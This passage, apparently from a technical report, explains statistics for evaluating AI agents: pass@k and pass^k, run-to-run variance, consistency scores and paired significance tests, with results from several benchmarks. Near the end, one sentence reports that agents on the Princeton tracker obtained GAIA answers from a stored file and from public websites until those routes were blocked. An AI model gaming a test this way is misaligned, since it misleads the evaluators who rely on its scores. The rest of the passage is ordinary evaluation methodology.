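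The weights are never negative, so if the curves do not cross, the arm whose curve is at least as high at every *τ* scores at least as high on every pass@k and every pass^k. Statisticians call this relationship between the curves *first-order stochastic dominance*. According to *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), it is equivalent to having at least as high an average for every bounded function that never falls as *p* rises. That arm therefore also does at least as well under, for example, majority voting between two possible answers.

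Curves can cross without a reversal. In the earlier example of two arms with a pass@1 of 50%, the first arm ties or leads on every pass@k and pass^k, but between 0.4 and 0.6 its curve is at 20% while the second arm's is at 80%. A tester who cares about tasks solved at least half the time would therefore prefer the second arm.

In practice, testers draw the curve from observed success rates, which chance spreads out more than the true probabilities. If a tester ran the agentic arm in the 100-task example four times per task, it would pass about 24 tasks in all four runs. The observed curve would therefore still be at 24% when *τ* = 1, although no task has a *p* above 0.70. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating the distribution of *p* over all tasks together. It fits a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, a flexible family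 of curves between 0 and 1, to the success counts and calculates pass^k from the fitted distribution. On mathematics and science questions with ten trials each, the average error in pass^60 was 4.9 points with this method and 12.0 points with the observed rates. When the number of trials was at least *k*, the ordinary unbiased estimates were more accurate.

### Reversals caused by training

Published reversals mostly compare different models, or one model before and after training, rather than an agentic arm with a bounded arm. They still show that the distributions needed for a reversal occur in real data.

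Some of the clearest cases involve reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. *Beyond Pass@k* reports results for several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems unlike those used in training. The versions trained with the GRPO and GSPO algorithms had almost the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). The GRPO version solved more problems with a probability of at least 0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%), while the GSPO version solved more with a probability of at least 0.8 (15.4% against 12.0%).

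Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large *k*. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to problems that the original model very rarely solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and training uses eight attempts at a time, 92% of those groups contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare correct solution may disappear before it is reinforced. In Zhou's simplified model, *p* rises to 1 on problems above some threshold and falls to 0 on those below it.

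Suppose training raises *p* from 0.5 to 1 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0 on another. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 50% and pass^2 from 12.5% to 50%. Pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%, because the original model would almost certainly have solved the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found the predicted pattern in three separate training runs. The losses were among problems that the original model could solve only occasionally.

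A fixed script might similarly make an arm dependable on common cases and unable to handle rare ones, but Zhou's experiments do not test that. Guessing can also raise pass@k when *k* is large. In one set of probability problems in *Beyond Pass@k*, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and the untrained model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. An agentic arm could also raise its pass@k by guessing on tasks with few possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a refund.

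### Thinkingbox

Much larger differences appear in Thinkingbox, the set of business tasks that Milletarì and Kundu also used. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on its 507 tasks, with 20 trials of each. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In one, a customer wants to upgrade a shop membership, and the agent has to ask for the details it needs before changing the record. A trial passes only if the final database contains every required change and no others, and some tasks also have requirements for the final reply.

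The table shows four of the models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed 20 times in 20 | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 | 17.6 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a point of each other on pass@1, and their 95% confidence intervals almost coincide. Kimi's share of tasks solved at least once is 23 points higher than Astra's, but Astra's share solved every time is 32 points higher than Kimi's. Astra either passed all 20 trials or failed all 20 on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi did so on only a fifth. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also have similar averages and differ in the same way, though less sharply. The ranking also reverses between Opus and Kimi, despite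 a 9-point gap in pass@1. Opus is well ahead on tasks passed every time, and Kimi leads by 15 points on tasks passed at least once.

The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 with the shortcut (c/n)^k. They preferred it because the unbiased estimate makes weak models hard to tell apart. With 20 trials, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed every time. The published figure is 4.2 points higher than that share for Kimi and 1.3 points higher for Astra, but the two are identical for Opus. The shortcut could produce that match only if Opus had no task with 17, 18 or 19 successes. That is unlikely because Opus had mixed results on 160 tasks, so its published figure is probably the share of tasks passed every time.

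The shortcut inflates scores only on tasks that an arm solves some of the time, so it raises the less consistent arm's average more and makes reversals look smaller. In the 100-task example with four trials per task, it would give the agentic arm an average pass^4 of 38.7% instead of the true 24.0%, and the bounded arm 61.5% instead of 60.0%. The bounded arm's lead would shrink from 36 points to 23. On Thinkingbox, the bias is far too small to explain the gap between Kimi and the two more consistent models.

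Technical errors are a more serious concern for such a strict measure. Li and colleagues count a trial as failed if, for example, the connection to the model fails. If that happened in 1% of trials, a model that otherwise always succeeded would pass all 20 trials of a task only 82% of the time, while its pass@20 would be almost unchanged. Differences in the reliability of the companies' services could therefore cause part of a reversal. As in τ-bench, the simulated customer's changing wording may also explain some of the inconsistency.

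### FinancialAuditBench

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on work that junior auditors do. Each of the 45 tasks gives the agent an invented company's records and a spreadsheet to complete, such as one that checks recorded cash against bank statements. To pass, the spreadsheet has to meet every applicable criterion, usually about ten. Each model attempted each task eight times. The table shows results for two pairs of models, in percent.

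| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4 | 38 | 58 | 21 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.9 | 41 | 58 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.1 | 45 | 60 | 21 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 | 33 | 44 | 22 | 18 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are practically tied on pass@1, with 106 and 104 successes in 360 trials. At *k* = 2, Kimi leads slightly on pass@2 and GLM leads by almost the same amount on pass^2, as follows from the first identity. At *k* = 8, they tie on pass@8 because each solved 26 tasks at least once, but GLM passed seven tasks every time and Kimi passed none every time. GLM's other 50 successes were spread over 19 tasks, an average of fewer than three per task, whereas Kimi averaged four successes in eight trials across its 26 tasks.

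DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash rank in opposite order on single-success and consistency metrics. DeepSeek leads on pass@1 and solved 27 tasks at least once, compared with Gemini's 20, but Gemini passed eight tasks every time and DeepSeek passed one.

These results come from only 45 spreadsheet tasks, which fall into eight types repeated across six companies. Averaged over the 11 models, the success rate was 4% for accounts receivable and 95% for checking that the list of journal entries was complete. A model that had mastered one easy type could gain most of a seven-task lead on pass^8 from that type alone.

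Huang and colleagues also ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. GLM-5.2 ran at high effort and Kimi K3 at medium. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 rose from 24% at the lowest effort to 71% at the highest, so the difference between GLM and Kimi may come partly from the setting.

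## How much identical runs differ, and why

People who repeat an evaluation use "variance" for three different things. The first is the spread of the overall score, as when an arm scores 31% in one run and 33% in the next. The second is flipping, in which single tasks pass in one run and fail in another. The third is low trace reproducibility, meaning that an arm takes different steps from run to run. These are only loosely connected, so a score can stay at 31% while a fifth of the tasks change outcome.

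### A steady total can hide flipping tasks

The spread of the total can be derived from the flipping of single tasks. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result of a trial is then *p*, and its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the trials in a run are independent, their variances add up, so the number of successes has a variance equal to the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. The score is that number divided by the number of tasks, *N*, which divides the variance by *N*²:

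- variance of a run's score = (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks) / *N*² = (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / *N*

Two trials of a task with pass probability *p* have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *f* is the share of tasks that change outcome between two typical runs, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is *f*/2, and the standard deviation of a run's score over *N* tasks is √(*f*/(2*N*)). With 500 tasks and *f* = 20%, 100 tasks change outcome between two runs, but the standard deviation of the score is only 1.4 percentage points. Most of the changes cancel, because about as many tasks go from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

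In the earlier example with 100 tasks, a run's score would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points for the agentic arm and 1.1 points for the bounded arm.

Six runs of an early coding agent show how differences on individual tasks can cancel out in the totals. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports these runs, which used GPT-4 on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The runs solved 52, 54, 54, 56, 52 and 55 tasks, or 17.3% to 18.7%. Across all six, the agent solved 98 different tasks (32.7%) at least once. The published pass@2 of 23.9% implies that an average pair of runs disagreed on about 36 tasks, although no two totals differed by more than four.

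Those six totals were unusually close. Their standard deviation was about 0.5 points, while the formula predicts 1.4. Six independent runs would be that close only about one time in fifty, so a tester who took 0.5 points as the agent's normal spread would probably be too confident about the next run.

An exact tie can also occur by chance. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate parts of web pages, reports two runs of GPT-5 mini working from screenshots alone. The model scored 52.5% on 278 tasks both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 in each direction. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, 48 changes balance exactly about 11% of the time.

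Averaging in other scores can make a total vary even less between runs. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. The model's overall quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results. Those checks are only one of the index's six components, so even large changes in their results move the index very little.

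The amount of flipping varies widely between studies:

- *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts at web-development tasks by the same model, with the temperature at 0. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) flipped. For a second model, 12.7% did.
- *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) found mixed results over three runs in 22.8% of combinations of task and agent configuration.
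- *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, found mixed results over three runs in 30.6% of combinations of task and model.
- In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the model Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 every time, two in four runs out of five, and six never.

These figures depend on the number of runs, because a task that is run more often has more chances to both succeed and fail. If a task succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance of a mixed record is 3*p*(1 − *p*) over three runs and 2*p*(1 − *p*) over two. Dividing the three-run share by 1.5 therefore gives the share of tasks whose results differ between two runs. That share is about 15% for the coding sessions and 20% for the cockpit tasks. For Astra it is under 2%, so results don't have to vary much between runs. A model that either knows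 how to do a task or has no way to do it gets nearly the same results every time.

It also takes many tasks for flips to cancel out. In *WatchPoint*, 11.5% of the 980 tasks flipped between runs, which typically moves the total score by about a percentage point, but the score for one project with about 20 tasks fell from 25% to zero. Flips can't cancel when there is only one task, as in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, where Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored every resulting program on a million flights the agents never saw. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing (0.0107 on their accuracy scale) was larger than the spread between the averages of the six pairings (0.0095). When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came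 out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The variance formula assumes that the tasks in a run succeed or fail independently. If a tool slows down for a whole run, many tasks fail together and the totals spread out more than the formula predicts. If the totals from several runs vary much more than predicted, this suggests that something affected whole runs.

### Ten runs of twelve configurations

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the most thorough measurements of run-to-run spread. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which an agent changes the code and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop. They ran each combination ten times at its recommended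 temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 120 runs and 60,000 attempts.

The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Average, recommended temperature | Standard deviation | Average, temperature 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
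| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could therefore see an improvement of two or three points even if the change did nothing. Extra runs can widen the gap between the best and worst runs but never narrow it. The gap averages about three standard deviations with ten runs and about 1.7 with three, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies.

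By the formula above, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that about 110 tasks change outcome between two runs. This figure is rough because each standard deviation is estimated from only ten runs and so has an error of about 25%.

Temperature 0 did not make the runs repeatable. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six combinations and rose in the other four. The rise is small enough to be chance, though Bjarnason and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. The data rule out a large reduction in spread. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also scored lower at temperature 0, by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym.

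The same agent's score varied widely depending on how its repeated attempts were counted. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. Devstral-2 with nano-agent scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three metrics.

In their introduction, Bjarnason and colleagues describe a gap of up to 24.9 points "between best-case and worst-case performance". Their detailed results show that this gap is pass@5 minus pass@1 for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and 27.1 for Devstral-2 with nano-agent.

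All twelve configurations were agentic, so the experiment measures how much agents vary but not whether a bounded configuration of the same model would vary less.

### How early two attempts separate

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task token by token to find where they diverged. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, half of the pairs had diverged by the 5th token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, half had diverged by the 9th and 32nd tokens, respectively. Attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

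In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a Python web framework, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, the class that splits long lists into pages. Two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote that it would "search for the Paginator class" in one attempt and "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied more of the code and solved the task.

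The example shows how a trivial difference in wording can lead to different actions, but not that the wording decided the outcome. The narrower search still found the right file, and the model made its error later, when it placed the code. Early separation is also unremarkable. If two attempts choose the same next token 95% of the time, half of all pairs will have separated by the 14th token, including pairs in which both attempts succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not compare outcomes on short and long tasks.

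### Which steps differ

Differences between steps are easier to interpret than differences between tokens. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a system Adobe uses to answer questions about product documentation. The model decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop, then writes an answer from the pages it found. Gupta and colleagues asked it 739 questions, ten times each, and recorded whether it found the page known to contain the answer. It found the page in 61.5% of attempts. It succeeded at least once for 69.4% of the questions and all ten times for 50.9%.

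Gupta and colleagues then compared every pair of answers to the same question. A second model judged that the answers in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, differed in meaning. For each of these pairs, the researchers located the first step at which the attempts differed.

| First difference | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches (number, tool or wording) | 43.9% |
| Written answer, after the same searches | 18.0% |
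| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Number of search rounds | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. For example, the model ran four searches in one attempt at a question about usage reporting and three in another. Gupta and colleagues suggest that code could keep such decisions constant. Their figures don't show that this would help, because the researchers excluded pairs with equivalent answers. If the number of searches differs just as often in those pairs, it may have little to do with why answers differ. Counting only the first difference in each pair also favours early steps over later ones that may matter more.

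Fixing the searches would not remove the differences that arise in the writing. Of the 1,454 pairs that differed only in the written answer, 185 contained contradictory facts. One answer said that users cannot reset a certain kind of test environment, and another said that they can, "with caution".

Gupta and colleagues also tested a simpler system that searches once and then answers. It found the right page in 61.8% of attempts, about as often as the agentic system. The documents supported a larger share of its statements (95.7% against 82.9%), but its answers covered much less of what users had asked (74.4% against 97.0%). The published hit rate for the simpler system is an average over attempts, so the two systems' repeatability can't be compared.

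Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared the tool calls models made when repeating the same task. Six models attempted each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email, ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared the order of tools between attempts by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tool names into the other. The average similarity was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, the details passed to a tool such as a date or a search phrase, had an average overlap of only 0.69.

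Models succeeded more often on tasks where they called tools in a consistent order across runs. Combinations of model and task with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Consistency in the tools' arguments had no clear relationship with success. This fits the idea that different search phrases can work equally well, but a model cannot make up for a skipped step. However, the grading partly accounts for the link between tool order and success, because an attempt had to use every required tool to count as correct.

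Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and suggested monitoring only those. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so many attempts consisted mostly of their first two steps.

The order of actions is less stable on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used the same kind of measure for the order of actions on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Their 15 agents scored between 0.58 and 0.78. Every agent scored higher, from 0.77 to 0.90, on a second measure that compares only how often each kind of action occurs. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents vary less in which actions they take than in the order they take them. The two measures compare different things on different scales, so the size of the gap between the scores has no simple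 meaning.

### Variation from outside the agent

Some differences between runs come from the grader rather than the agent, since a language model may give the same attempt different marks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, separates the two effects. Scores from three complete runs of GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. In a separate experiment, a model graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4's attempts three times, and the standard deviation was 0.95 points. For Kimi 2.6, it was 0.70 points across complete runs and 0.79 across repeated gradings. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, but the grader clearly caused a good part of the variation. Grading stored attempts repeatedly measures the grader's variation without running the agent again.

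Changes in the service hosting the model can also make identical runs differ. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model's name and the agent's version, but the hosting company's software, its load or the machines handling each request could still change. Their measured spread therefore includes any effects of such changes, as it would for any team using a hosted model. Retraining the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so retraining accounts for almost none of the spread.

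### Separating repeatability from accuracy

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) measures flipping directly, but it also depends on accuracy. It is zero both for an arm that always fails and for one that always succeeds. If a developer improves an arm so that *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.50 on every task, the share of tasks that flip between two runs rises from 9.5% to 50%. The improved arm is less repeatable, but it is still better because it succeeds ten times as often.

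The problem is smallest when two arms have similar average success rates. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4%, but their pass^3 scores were 50.7% and 42.5%. Average accuracy doesn't account for that gap, so Qwen's results were steadier on those tasks.

Researchers have proposed scores meant to separate repeatability from accuracy when arms have different averages. Rabanser and colleagues define *outcome consistency* as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the observed success rate. A task scores 1 if its outcome is always the same and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Multiplying out the square gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the score is the raw variance reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with no adjustment for accuracy.

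Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the *intraclass correlation*, a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers apply to repeated measurements. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The total variance is *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is pass@1, so with many tasks and trials the intraclass correlation equals 1 − (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / (*m*(1 − *m*)), where *p* is a task's success probability. The fraction subtracted from 1 is the average variance between identical runs of a task, divided by the largest value it could have at that pass@1. The intraclass correlation is 1 if every task always or never succeeds, and 0 if all tasks have the same *p*.

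The table applies both scores to some invented arms, with pass^2 for comparison.

| Arm | pass@1 | Tasks that flip between two runs | Outcome consistency | Intraclass correlation | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | undefined | 0% |
| *p* = 0.05 on every task | 5% | 9.5% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.3% |
| *p* = 0.50 on every task | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| *p* = 0.95 on every task | 95% | 9.5% | 0.81 | 0 | 90.3% |
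| Always solves half, never the rest | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The arm that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. That score is accurate, since the arm's results never change, but it is useless for choosing an arm. The arm's intraclass correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero) because its results don't vary between tasks or between runs of the same task.

Another weakness of the intraclass correlation is that it depends on the choice of tasks. The arm with *p* = 0.95 on every task scores 0, although two of its runs agree on more than 90% of them. Adding an equal number of impossible tasks would raise the arm's score to 0.90.

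Intraclass correlation and outcome consistency can also rank real systems in opposite orders. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 26 hardest questions. GPT-4o answered correctly 6.6% of the time and had an intraclass correlation of 0.304, while GPT-5 reached 44.2% and 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent. But based on their published variances, GPT-4o switched between right and wrong answers on about 9% of the questions from one run to another, and GPT-5 on about 19%. Outcome consistency would therefore be about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5. GPT-4o would score higher because it failed so consistently.

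On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77.3% against 63.5%) but less consistent on both scores. Its intraclass correlation was lower (0.496 against 0.735), and it flipped on more of the questions (about 18% against 13%). This comparison used only 50 questions.

Both scores depend on the number of trials, because chance spreads out the observed success rates. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. Measured outcome consistency is also too high on average with few trials. For a task with *p* = 0.5, the true value is 0, but five trials give 0.2 on average. Scores from studies with different numbers of trials are therefore not directly comparable.

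Running both configurations on the same tasks, with the same number of trials per task, avoids the problems with task choice and trial numbers, but the share of tasks that flip between success and failure still depends on accuracy. A tester can address this by reporting that share alongside pass@1, or by using pass^k, which doesn't reward consistent failure.

### The Princeton tracker

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University publish current results in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, it covered 15 agents on GAIA's 165 questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for grading errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it did not yet include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

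The agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least consistent agent had an accuracy of 50.3%. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than agents with accuracies between 62% and 71%. The formula produces this pattern when an agent fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly because smaller models fail more reliably, which is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

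The tracker's overall reliability score ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, and the most accurate agent ranked third. The score averages consistency, how well an agent handles faults and reworded instructions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Consistency covers steps and costs as well as outcomes. A high overall score therefore doesn't guarantee repeatable success.

According to the Princeton group, models released over two years have become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The group ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, so the results apply to particular agents and might change if code controlled more of the steps.

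The current figures also reflect two corrections. In an earlier version, the formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that passed four times out of five got the same score on that task as one that passed twice. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file stored alongside the task and from public websites, and it blocked both routes.

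## Comparing two arms task by task

If a tester gives each arm its own set of tasks, the difference between their averages depends partly on which arm got the easier set. When both arms attempt the same tasks, the tester can subtract one arm's success rate from the other's on each task, which cancels out the difficulty they share. In a *paired comparison*, the tester averages these differences and uses their spread to estimate how certain the average is.

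The two arms must face the same task in every respect, including the starting records, time limit, permissions and grader. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one arm would have worked on the original code repository and the other on a transformed copy. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid, although the tasks had the same names in both arms.

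### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose arms A and B each make *K* trials of each of *N* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the jobs the arms might face. Two things make the observed difference vary from task to task. The true difference, *p*_A − *p*_B, is larger on some tasks than on others. Chance also affects each observed success rate. One trial has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *K* independent trials has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. On a given task the two arms' trials are independent of each other, so their variances add. Averaging over *N* tasks divides the total by *N*:

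- paired variance = [variance of (*p*_A − *p*_B) + (average *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + average *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / *K*] / *N*

If each arm had its own random sample of *N* tasks, the variance would be:

- unpaired variance = [variance of *p*_A + variance of *p*_B + (average *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + average *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / *K*] / *N*

The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is positive when tasks that are hard for one arm tend to be hard for the other. Pairing therefore removes 2 × covariance / *N* and leaves the chance term as it was. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out this analysis for comparing two models. If *p* varies equally in both arms and has a correlation of 0.5 between them, pairing halves the part of the variance that comes from tasks. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives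 a half.)

Pairing helps less when the two arms succeed on different tasks. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the agentic arm had the same *p* on every task, so the covariance was zero and pairing would not have helped.

### A worked example

In this invented example, each arm attempts ten refund tasks five times.

| Task | Agentic, successes in 5 | Bounded, successes in 5 | Difference in success rate |
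|---|---|---|---|
| Full-price refund | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Return window expired | 4 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Damaged on arrival | 4 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Restocking fee | 3 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Gift without a receipt | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial refund | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Order number missing | 4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Two orders in one message | 3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Customer changes the request | 2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Conflicting policy clauses | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
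| Average success rate | 66% | 58% | +8 points |

The standard error of an estimate is the square root of its variance, and indicates how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 32.9 points, and dividing by √10 gives a paired standard error of 10.4 points. The unpaired calculation uses the variances of the two arms' success rates, 0.054 and 0.191, and gives √((0.054 + 0.191)/10), or 15.6 points. An unpaired study would need more than twice as many tasks per arm to be as precise as this paired one. But the 95% confidence interval for the agentic arm's lead still runs from −16 to +32 points, so ten tasks are too few to show which arm is better on average.

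*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for pairs of models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 4, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 1 and 2. Together, the two steps lower the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Separate confidence intervals for each arm can hide a clear difference. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared multi-step pipelines with a single model call on 635 rules. The intervals around individual scores extended 15 to 25 points either way. With GPT-5.3-chat, one pipeline still beat the single call by 24.3 points, and in a paired test the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was less than one in a thousand.

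### One trial per task: McNemar's test

With one trial per arm, each task has one of four results: both arms pass, both fail, only A passes or only B passes. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the tasks on which the arms disagree. If the arms are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. When *b* tasks favour A and *c* favour B, the exact p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good arms, is:

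- *p*-value = 2 × the sum of C(*b* + *c*, *i*) / 2^(*b* + *c*) for *i* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

(If *b* = *c*, the p-value is 1.) *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses this formula for fewer than 25 disagreements. For 25 or more, it compares (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) with a chi-square distribution, although a computer can calculate the exact p-value for any realistic number of disagreements.

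Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, applied the exact test to two configurations of a coding agent. The control configuration showed the model the whole conversation and stopped when it filled the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The alternative shortened old tool results and interrupted the model when it repeated itself. Both are agentic arms, but the comparison has the same form as one between an agentic and a bounded arm. With a medium-sized window, the results on 169 software issues were:

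| | Control solved | Control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative solved | 67 | 20 |
| Alternative failed | 9 | 73 |

The alternative solved 87 issues and the control 76, a difference of 6.5 points. The unpaired standard error is 5.4 points and the paired one is 3.1. A split of 20 to 9 has a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but Lewis's 95% bootstrap interval (explained below) runs from 0.6 to 13.0 points and excludes zero. Because the evidence is borderline and the two methods disagree on significance, a tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

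McNemar's test accounts for chance in the overall split, but it cannot show which tasks the arms truly differ on. Some of those 29 issues would probably have changed outcome if Lewis had run the same configuration twice.

### Several trials per task

When each task has several trials per arm, the tester first calculates each arm's success rate on the task and the difference between the two rates. The *paired t-test* then divides the average difference across tasks by its paired standard error and compares the result with a threshold that depends on the number of tasks, not the number of trials.

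Jarmak used this test after a single run put one coding configuration 0.054 ahead of another, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. In three new trials of each of the five tasks, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task fell to zero. The t statistic was 2.41, below the threshold of 2.776 for five tasks.

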